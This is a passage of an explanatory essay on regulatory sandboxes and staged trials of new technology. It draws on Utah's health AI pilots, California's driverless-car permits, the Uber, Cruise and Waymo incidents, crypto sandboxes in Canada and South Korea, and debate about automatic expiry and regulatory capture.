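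In October Utah approved three more health pilots, some of which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators along with them (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne service, from Nolla Health, can diagnose patients and start them on a new treatment, which Doctronic's AI can't do.

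The office has greatly tightened the rules for such trials. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full human review. Doctors can move to checking prescriptions afterwards only once they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's system would meet that threshold only if the 97% figure counted, rather than the 91%.

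## How were driverless cars tested on public roads?

California removes drivers from self-driving cars in stages, much as Utah planned to remove doctors from prescription renewals. A manufacturer must test first with a trained driver behind the wheel and then with nobody in the driver's seat before it can open the service to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage.

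In road trials, unlike financial and medical ones, many of the people at risk never agreed to take part. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with test cars, and the victims of the two best-known failures were both pedestrians.

### California's three permits

California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. It must also submit a "structured safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Heavy trucks, which California previously banned from such testing, need 500,000 miles per stage.

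State law also requires the maker to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. It needs further permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a remote driver, who can control the car, needs a dedicated permit, and a remote assistant, who only gives it information or advice, needs an ordinary driving licence. Makers must also report the miles their cars have driven and more information about collisions, so the state can calculate a crash rate. The FCA's published review didn't give enough information to calculate a similar rate for financial harm.

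The mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. If a car completed 100,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash rate at 30 per million miles. The human drivers in the independent study of Waymo had about four crashes per million miles. A car that crashes several times as often as a person could therefore complete both testing stages without a crash, so the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case.

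The DMV's powers after it grants a permit are more useful. Under the new rules, it can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather its cars operate in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define unreasonable risk. The DMV can therefore act on unforeseen problems, but companies can't know in advance which results would end their trials.

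Covington adds that makers need a permit modification for certain listed changes. They can release new software under the existing permit if it makes none of those changes, even if it alters how the car drives.

### Federal and British limits

The federal government regulates the vehicle itself. American makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, some of which were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. A company that wants to leave those out can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption. In early 2026 the law still capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. The first exemption for an automated vehicle went to Nuro in 2020 and covered up to 5,000 delivery vehicles over two years.

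Companies have long wanted a higher cap. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed its own version. A House proposal in early 2026 would have raised the cap to 90,000.

If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would cover 125 million miles. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, that fleet would be involved in 1.5 deaths a year, while a fleet of 90,000 would be involved in 54.

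The cap also does not address most of the risk from new software, because it applies only to cars that lack standard parts. It does not limit how many driverless cars a company can put on the road if they keep standard parts such as the steering wheel. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

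Britain has started more cautiously. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government expected the full system to begin in the second half of 2027, but planned to allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services with no safety driver from spring 2026.

In Britain, the operator of a taxi-like pilot needs a government permit and the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore block a trial on its streets. In Texas, city officials can't regulate autonomous vehicles at all, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Waymo still describes its London service as a plan.

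### Uber in Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software switched between labels for her, such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected an emergency, a built-in delay held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added the delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms.

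Uber relied on the safety driver to catch such mistakes, but the driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. The doctors who check an AI's notes may lose concentration in the same way, but they usually have more than a few seconds to regain it.

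Arizona required neither a testing permit nor a safety plan. Uber had moved its cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company was testing without a permit. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that the state require companies to apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive safety drivers.

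Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state after eight days. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its investigation. A permit like California's might not have prevented Herzberg's death, since it also relies on a safety driver at the first stage. But with an application, officials could have asked Uber why it considered one safety driver enough.

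### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had already reached California's final stage when its worst accident happened, and regulators were already worried about the company. In August 2023, eight days after the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise expand its paid service, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet following a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

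On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured.

The smaller fleet made such an accident less likely on any given night, but no less severe. Pulling over is a sensible default after many minor collisions, but it is dangerous when somebody is under the car. A cap on the number of cars can't reveal that danger unless such an accident happens.

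Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing all of it. The firm also found that the staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October.

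The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the DMV had the full video, so Cruise's silence accounts for about half of the delay. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could return to an earlier stage. Two days after the suspension, it halted driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision.

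Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

The DMV's power to suspend worked once it had the facts, and the involvement of several agencies made it harder for an incomplete account to go uncorrected. But California depended on the company for the most important evidence, as regulators of new technology often do.

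### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has by far the strongest published safety record. Up to June 2026, it counts about 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table shows its main results, with crash numbers calculated from its rounded figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
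|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 78 | About 435 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 185 | About 1,025 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86% and those that injured motorcyclists by 82%.

The human figures are estimates of how many crashes, regardless of fault, average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison is fair only if the driving is similar. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, for example, so including freeway miles only in Waymo's figures would make its cars look safer relative to human drivers. An earlier version of the data page used human crash rates for surface streets (Waymo).

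Waymo wrote this analysis itself, but anyone can check part of it because the company takes its crash data from reports that NHTSA requires and publishes the data files (Waymo, 2025). Quartz (2026) reports that the research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has passed peer review. The independent study mentioned earlier also found far fewer crashes.

An error in the estimate for human drivers could change the size of the benefit but is unlikely to remove it. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high to erase an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

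The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's main comparison combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, so it gives no separate death rate. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would involve about 3.3 deaths. In 2025 at least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, though in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo.

If those were the only deaths, Waymo's death rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 1.20. But with so few deaths, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be about 2.3, nearly twice the human rate.

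The fall in serious injuries suggests that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths. This inference is reasonable for ordinary collisions, because a car that avoids most serious crashes should avoid most fatal ones. It is less reliable for faults that human drivers rarely have, such as driving at speed into a closed construction zone. A few such faults could raise the death rate while hardly affecting the number of injuries.

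### How a fleet learns

A driverless fleet learns centrally. The cars record what happens on the road, and engineers look through the recordings for mistakes and unusual situations. They use these to retrain the models or rewrite other parts of the software. They then test the new version, mostly in simulation, and send it to the fleet. A mistake in Atlanta can therefore change how a car drives in Phoenix. Each car's software stays the same between releases, so the fleet is a periodic learning system.

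This is a great advantage over human drivers, who learn mainly from their own mistakes. But a fault in a new version spreads to every car that receives it. The best-documented example involves school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This seems to have caused no trouble until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo gave NHTSA this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

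| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release with the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo has deployed the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car passes a school bus in the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
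| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin school district has counted 24 violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo had finished updating its cars three weeks before it filed the recall report, so no car went back to a garage for the recall. The update reached the whole fleet 18 days after Waymo decided on the fix. Finding the fault took longer, up to 38 days from the first known case to that decision.

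Releasing software gradually should limit this kind of damage. Waymo did not put the faulty version into broad use until nearly four weeks after its release date, but the company knew of no case from that period. A small number of cars may meet too few stopped school buses to reveal a fault that appears only in some of those encounters, and a trial with 250 patients has the same limitation.

Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed the fault either, because the company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but no collisions. Its own monitoring found the first case, and cameras on the school buses recorded others. A regulator who waited for injuries would have missed the fault, so a trial needs to count dangerous mistakes as well as the harm they cause.

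### What happened after the fix

The fix stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the bus's way. Waymo thought its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these incidents may have involved cars without the fix, which did not reach every car until 17 November.

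On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. These details are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

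The car had stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. The November update had corrected one cause of the problem, but the same dangerous result could still happen another way. When a company reports that it has fixed a fault, a regulator should therefore check whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped, as well as whether the company has corrected the code.

Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning. Austin's schools have reported thousands of such violations in a school year, and officials say that human drivers commit the vast majority (School Bus Fleet). But human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison would require counting how often each meets a stopped bus.

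NHTSA reported in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine why. The fault had been in broad use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards included roughly nine months of school, so more than 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix if the monthly rate had stayed the same. A bare majority would be consistent with a fall of about three quarters in that rate.

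Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, so the public can't tell which is closer to the truth. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The fix did not end the problem in November 2025.

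The district had asked for a simpler safeguard, which was for Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. The district could record violations and issue $300 tickets, but it could not order a pause. A limit of a few hours a day would have cost Waymo some business while protecting children until the company had shown that the fix worked.

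### Limits on where the cars can drive

Waymo has accepted such limits for other faults. In one 2026 recall, a car could slow down but still drive into standing water on a faster road. Waymo had no full remedy yet, so it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA). In another recall, a car could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software (NHTSA).

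These limits work quickly because they don't require engineers to find the cause of the fault first. The same central control that spreads a fault can keep every car out of the situation where that fault is dangerous. It is harder to know when to lift the limits.

Waymo's cars later returned to California's freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars were especially likely to make the same mistake because they shared the same software, although three human drivers might also follow one another through a gap in the cones.

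The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the agency cited the repeated entries into construction zones and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on another freeway, and concluded that earlier corrective action had not been enough. Waymo said the construction zone incident involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

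This was a much better response than the one to Cruise. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, and it restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, so Waymo could continue its service on ordinary streets. The ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. But Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety. Before lifting the ban, the DMV could ask Waymo to test the new software on many recorded and staged construction closures, and then let a few cars back onto the freeway with safety drivers.

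## When does a trial end, and what happens afterwards?

California's freeway ban on Waymo will last until the company corrects the problems, whereas a sandbox usually has an end date from the start. When that date arrives, somebody has to decide what happens to a service that people may have come to rely on.

A trial can end because its time runs out, the firm gets a full licence, someone stops it early, or a change in the general rule makes the sandbox unnecessary. The table shows who bears the burden of proof in each case and what happens if nobody does anything.

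| Ending | Who has to show what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The firm must show why the trial should continue | The service stops |
| Full authorisation | The firm must show that it meets the ordinary requirements | The firm can't expand |
| Early termination | The regulator usually has to show harm or a broken condition | The trial continues |
| Change in the general rule | The ministry or legislature must show that the new rule would work for every firm | The old rule stays in force |

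The last column matters because regulators are busy and often don't act. When Doctronic's first year in Utah ended, it was not publicly clear whether the state had extended the trial.

A firm can use its trial results to support an application for full authorisation, and the EU's AI Act provides for an exit report that helps it do so. But those results come from a small number of customers under close supervision, so they may be weak evidence of how the firm would cope with many more.

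Early termination is harder for a regulator, which may have to defend its decision against a firm with a lot to lose. The patent attorney Kwon (권, 2026) explains in a newspaper column, *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, that South Korean officials can suspend a trial or cancel the permission if the firm breaks a condition or the trial harms people's lives, health or safety. A stopping rule makes it easier to end a trial early because both sides have already agreed what evidence is enough to do so.

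Changing the general rule should require the most evidence, because the new rule will also apply to careless firms that nobody is watching. A successful trial shows only that one carefully chosen firm could offer the service safely while a regulator watched.

### Canada's crypto platforms

A firm can leave a sandbox without much changing. Canadian securities regulators used a sandbox to develop their approach to platforms where investors buy and store cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines the legal tools they used before, during and after the sandbox. The paper is a case study of one industry, so it can't show how customers would have fared without a sandbox.

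The regulators ran the sandbox using their existing power to waive or modify rules for individual firms, and they kept using that power long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation, and they didn't always match what the regulators expected in practice. In 2023 and 2024, for example, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets meant to hold a steady value) despite public statements suggesting that the terms forbade it.

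Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose their clients' assets. This had happened at QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform that collapsed in 2019, and later at FTX, which collapsed in 2022. But the regulators were slow to deal with other risks. They tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

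That finding counts against one of the main arguments for sandboxes, that they help regulators learn about new dangers early. A regulator can watch a trial closely and still look only for familiar problems.

Wealthsimple has operated under a long series of temporary waivers. In August 2020 it became the first crypto platform to get permission through the Canadian sandbox, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. Becomes Canada's First Registered Crypto Asset Platform* (2020). The regulators issued further decisions in June 2021 and June 2023, and another that December on substantially similar terms (Ontario Securities Commission's *Wealthsimple Investments Inc*). That permission was due to expire on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 the regulators granted four more years (Ontario Securities Commission's *In the Matter of Wealthsimple Investments Inc* (2025)). If Wealthsimple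 uses all four, its temporary permissions will have lasted more than nine years.

By then Wealthsimple was fully registered as an investment dealer, so in one sense it had graduated. But it still needed waivers from the general rules on prospectuses and trade reporting, which did not fit its crypto business. The 2025 decision relies on facts that Wealthsimple supplied, and it gives no figures for customers' losses or complaints under the earlier permission. Regulators also state in the decision that they will not treat it as a precedent, so a rival can't rely on getting the same terms.

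Other firms have had similar experiences to Wealthsimple's. Newton, another crypto platform, received a waiver in 2022, an extension in 2024 and then a further decision, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Newton Crypto Ltd*. AngelList, a site for investing in start-ups, received its first sandbox decision in 2016 and amended ones in 2018 and 2019, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions*.

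Sarro suggests deciding when regulators must replace individual waivers with a general rule. South Korea has tried to do this.

### South Korea's temporary permits

South Korea opened its programme in January 2019 and had approved 632 projects by January 2022, according to an official summary, *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper*. The programme offers two main kinds of permission. A demonstration exemption lets a firm test a product that existing rules would block, and a temporary permit lets a firm sell its product while the government works on the law.

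The exemptions lasted two years, and a firm could extend them once for two more. As the first ones ran out, some useful services risked having to close because ministries had not changed the law in time. In 2021 the government therefore let a firm convert its exemption into a temporary permit if the project had proved safe and work on the law had begun. The permit lasts until the new law is ready (Asia Economy's *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration*).

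Letting the service stay open when the law is late is fair to the firm, which can't control how fast a ministry works. But it also removes much of the pressure on the ministry to finish on time.

Legal change was slow from the start. By April 2020 the government had approved 227 projects. Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* reports that the government had finished changing the rules for 9 of them, partly changed the rules for 18 and begun preparing changes for 64. The other 136 projects, 60% of the total, had no legal change under way. The oldest approvals were only 15 months old, so this count doesn't show how many eventually led to a new law.

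In November 2022 a government committee considered projects in special regional zones whose test periods had finished. Five could go on sale at once because the rules had changed, and six others that had proved safe received temporary permits. The committee dealt with 21 more separately, according to Kim in *The 9th Regulatory Sandbox Committee Meeting Held*.

Some services have become very large on temporary permits. One lets public bodies and companies send official notices to people's phones instead of by post. It got its permit in 2019, and within a few years 402 institutions had used it to send about 300 million notices (Asia Economy's *Economic Effect of 100 Billion KRW from Regulatory Sandbox Implementation*). Any government would find it hard to shut down a service that widely used, even if its permit had an end date.

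For other firms, temporary status is a burden. In *Care Robots*, Yun (2026) reports that home-sharing services still depend on exemptions, although the business model is more than ten years old. Lucent Block, which sells small shares in buildings, entered the financial sandbox in 2021 and had to extend its permission because the permanent rules were late. Yun also found that officials repeatedly approve projects almost identical to earlier ones. If the first trial had led to a general rule, the later firms would not have needed to apply.

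South Korea tightened the rules for its industrial sandbox from 2026. Ministries previously only had to start revising the law after granting an exemption, but now they must finish before the exemption expires. Exemptions can last up to four years and temporary permits up to three, each with a possible two-year extension. If the new law is late, the firm keeps its exemption (Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* (2025)). The ministries' duty is therefore clearer than before, but missing the deadline still doesn't force a popular service to close.

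Some trials have led to general rules. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a change to privacy law that will let AI developers use personal data in ways that some could previously try only in a sandbox. According to Kwon, a developer must show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough and that the project serves a public need. It must also take extra precautions and get the privacy regulator's approval. The change takes effect six months after promulgation. Every developer can then apply under the same rule, but officials will still judge each project individually.

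Token securities, which are investments recorded on a shared digital ledger, have also moved from the sandbox into ordinary law (Choi, Han and colleagues, *Fintech 2026*, 2026).

### Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah published clearer evidence about harm in its sandbox for legal services, which is separate from its AI trials. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers, began letting selected firms have non-lawyer owners or provide legal help through trained non-lawyers and software. The office running the sandbox published how many services the firms had delivered and how many complaints it had received.

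A complaint rate is useful, but it can be much lower than the true rate of harm. Suppose firms deliver 10,000 services and two clients complain, a rate of one in 5,000. If only one harmed client in 20 complains, the true rate of harm is one in 250. Many clients can't tell good legal advice from bad, and some mistakes stay hidden for decades, such as a badly drafted will that may cause no trouble until the client dies.

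The court first planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years, until August 2027. It later narrowed the trial. Narrowing is often a sensible alternative to closing a trial, because a regulator can keep the services that seem worthwhile and stop admitting those that don't. But firms that joined under the broader rules may reasonably feel that the terms changed after they had invested.

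### Should permission expire automatically?

The case for automatic expiry is that temporary rules otherwise tend to become permanent. Each extension seems harmless because nothing terrible has happened so far. But customers come to depend on the service, the firm hires more people, and closing the service becomes harder every year. A regulator that would never have approved the service permanently at the start may end up doing so through repeated short extensions. The Canadian and Korean cases both fit this pattern.

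Automatic expiry can shut down good services and deter firms from applying. Suppose a service costs £400,000 to build and then earns £100,000 a year. A firm guaranteed four years will break even. A firm guaranteed only two years, with a 50% chance of two more, can expect to earn £300,000, so it should not apply.

There are some signs of this in South Korea. Applications to the sandbox for information technology fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and there were 33 in the first seven months of 2026. Noh (노, 2026) reports in *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다* that approvals for securities firms fell by 80% in a year, to 13 between January and September 2026. Noh describes a growing belief that it is hard to move into the regular system after a trial, but also blames delays to laws on digital assets. Slow decisions may be another reason. Yun reports that one telephone service waited more than a year while ministries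 disagreed about it. These figures are consistent with the argument about deterrence, but they don't show how much of the fall deterrence explains.

Both sides have valid concerns, and a regulator can address most of them by setting separate rules for the end date and the harm cap. When the trial period ends, the firm could keep serving existing customers while it waits for a decision, but could not take on new customers. That way, the firm would not lose everything because a ministry was slow, and the trial would not become a full launch by default.

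Similarly, Wealthsimple's latest permission in Canada still limits most ordinary clients outside five provinces to a net C$30,000 of certain cryptoassets in any 12 months. But the limit is per client, so it doesn't stop the platform from growing.

### Exit without a final version

All of this is harder for a learning system because it has no final version to approve when the trial ends. The newest version also usually has the least evidence behind it.

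Suppose an AI telephone service finishes its trial on version five. Version four took 2,000 calls without causing serious harm, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its harm rate. Version five has taken only 200 calls, also without serious harm, so its upper bound is 1.5%. Version five may well be better, since it has learned from more calls, but the regulator has much stronger evidence for version four.

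The regulator could freeze the system at version four. This is the easiest exit to judge because the firm's evidence only has to cover a product that already exists. But the service would stop improving and its performance could still drift, so the firm would have to come back for permission to update it. The freeze would have to cover stored memory, thresholds and standing instructions as well as the model's weights.

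Alternatively, the regulator could approve the process of change, as the FDA does with a PCCP. The firm then has to show that its tests reliably stop bad updates. A short trial provides little evidence of this, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of updates, not the number of calls.

If the firm retrains the system every month, a six-month trial includes six updates. Even if all six turn out well, as many as 39% of updates made this way could be bad, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of six good ones in a row. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of updates are bad, the firm would need 59 good updates in a row, which would take almost five years.

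The firm can speed this up without putting anyone at risk. It could make faulty versions, for example by training on mislabelled calls, and check whether its tests reject them. An outside body should choose the faults, or the firm may test only for those it already knows how to catch. Even then, real updates may go wrong in ways nobody thought to imitate.

The last option is to keep the system under supervision indefinitely. This suits a system that keeps changing, but it can lead to the situation Sarro describes, in which a growing number of firms operate on individual terms and there is no general rule. It also takes staff. If each of 19 firms updated its system monthly and each update took two days to review, the regulator would need 456 working days a year, or about two full-time people, for updates alone.

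A regulator can combine these approaches by reviewing only the larger changes. South Korea's financial authorities did this in April 2026, when they made a standing exception for cloud software to a rule that had kept banks' internal networks off the internet (Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026)). Firms no longer need individual permission for ordinary use, but according to Chambers, changes that fundamentally alter the security design or core systems still need formal approval under the older sandbox rules. Deciding which changes are fundamental is difficult for a learning system, because retraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal without altering its design.

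Kwon advises firms to specify in their sandbox applications when a change to the model or its data will require a new review and what will happen to the data after the trial.

### What an earlier version can't restore

When an update goes wrong, the obvious remedy is to go back to an earlier version. This works well for the system itself, as long as the firm has kept everything that affected its behaviour, including the weights, the instructions and the software around the model. If the model's supplier has since withdrawn it, the firm may have nothing to go back to.

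Deleting a recording made during a trial doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from the start without that recording, which can be expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to confirm that they have removed every trace of the recording.

In a Korean trial that began in May 2026, hospitals may film severely injured patients, many of them unconscious, for an AI system that supports their care. The patients can't agree beforehand, so the hospital asks for consent afterwards and must hide their identities, according to Kwon. If a patient refuses, the hospital can delete the film, but this won't undo any training a model has already done on it. The simplest safeguard would be to keep new recordings out of training until the patient has answered.

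The same problem can arise when permission expires. According to Yun, Kakao Mobility and Woowa Brothers needed sandbox exemptions to train AI on original street footage, which can show faces and number plates. If such an exemption ended without a change in the law, the firm would have to stop using the footage, but it would still have a model improved by that footage. The terms of the trial should specify whether the firm may keep that model. Otherwise, even a failed trial could give the firm a lasting advantage over rivals that followed the ordinary rule.

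Going back also can't undo how people have adapted. A clinic that relied on the telephone service might have let its nurses go, and it could not rehire them quickly. Even users who keep the service may be worse off for a while. If version five reliably asked callers about blood thinners and version four doesn't, a caller used to the question may assume that the answer no longer matters.

A firm can limit this dependence while the trial is still small by keeping the older service running alongside the new one, telling users that the trial may end, and occasionally sending some calls to the nurses so that they stay in practice. These precautions cost money and make the new service look less efficient, so firms will be tempted to drop them as soon as the trial seems to be going well. The regulator should therefore make them a condition of the trial and check, before granting any extension, that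 the nurses could still take over.

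## Do sandboxes make regulators side with the firms they supervise?

Before extending a trial, a regulator can check whether customers could manage without the service. But the check only helps if the regulator is willing to end a trial that fails it, and regulatory capture makes regulators less willing to do so.

In 1971, long before sandboxes existed, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms capture regulation and use it to keep competitors out. Allen is mainly concerned with forms of capture subtler than corruption, in which honest officials gradually adopt a firm's view of its product.

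Regulatory capture is hard to prove because a lenient decision may also be correct. A regulator might let a trial continue because its staff have grown attached to the firm, or because the product is safe. To tell these reasons apart, someone has to work out what an uninvolved regulator would have decided on the same evidence.

### How capture happens

A regulator that gets most of its information from a firm may see only what the firm chooses to show, as California's regulators found when Cruise's staff did not mention that a car had dragged a pedestrian. Even an honest firm decides what to measure. An auditor could check for this problem by summarising a random sample of the raw records without seeing the firm's summary. If the firm's version is regularly more favourable, and the regulator's decisions have followed it, the regulator has relied on the firm too much.

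Officials can also absorb a firm's outlook, which scholars call cognitive capture. Allen thinks complex technology makes this more likely, because officials who don't understand a product can't easily challenge the firm's account of it. An agency could test for capture by giving the same anonymous case file to officials who have worked closely with firms in the sandbox and to officials who have not. It would need to assign officials to the sandbox team at random, since volunteers may already have been enthusiastic about new technology.

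Career ties are a more familiar worry, because an official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason not to annoy future employers. Researchers could compare the decisions of officials who later joined the industry with those of colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed. The officials who left could prove either more lenient or stricter, because being strict and knowing the rules well might also impress employers. Allen gives no figures on how many sandbox staff go on to work for firms they supervised.

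The last route is the most specific to sandboxes. An agency that has publicly chosen a firm and helped it prepare will be embarrassed if the firm fails. If this affects its decisions, the agency will probably be slower to act against sandbox firms than against others. Suppose it usually investigates outside firms once they reach 20 complaints per 10,000 customers, but investigates sandbox firms only at 60. That would suggest favouritism, unless the sandbox firms' complaints were less serious. Comparing only the number of penalties would be misleading, because the agency picked firms it expected to behave well, and they may receive fewer penalties for that reason.

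### Allen's case against sandboxes

Allen first argues that a regulator learns nothing from a sandbox about firms that already comply with the law and don't need a trial, or about firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. For example, suppose 100 firms sell AI lending tools. Sixty follow the rules, 30 claim to be exempt, and ten apply to a sandbox, which admits five. If the worst practices are among the 30, the regulator won't discover them by watching the five, however closely.

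The sample can also be tiny. When Allen wrote, Arizona's financial sandbox had one participant and 13 alumni from the previous five years.

Allen argues that once a firm is inside a sandbox, the agency can become its "cheerleader" and be tempted to loosen the rules further to help it succeed. Canada's crypto regulators could legally have stopped the platforms from operating, but Allen quotes Sarro's observation that doing so might have interfered with the regulators' efforts to appear friendly to innovation. This motive is plausible, but it is inferred from what the regulators did.

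Allen also expects agencies to keep what they learn to themselves. An official who wants one firm to succeed may not want to help a regulator running a trial for its rival. Allen names poor communication between regulators as one cause of the 2008 financial crisis, but there is little evidence that sandboxes have made communication worse. The Global Financial Innovation Network's only round of cross-border trials drew 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. One explanation Allen gives is that firms had to satisfy different rules in each country, which is unrelated to secrecy between regulators.

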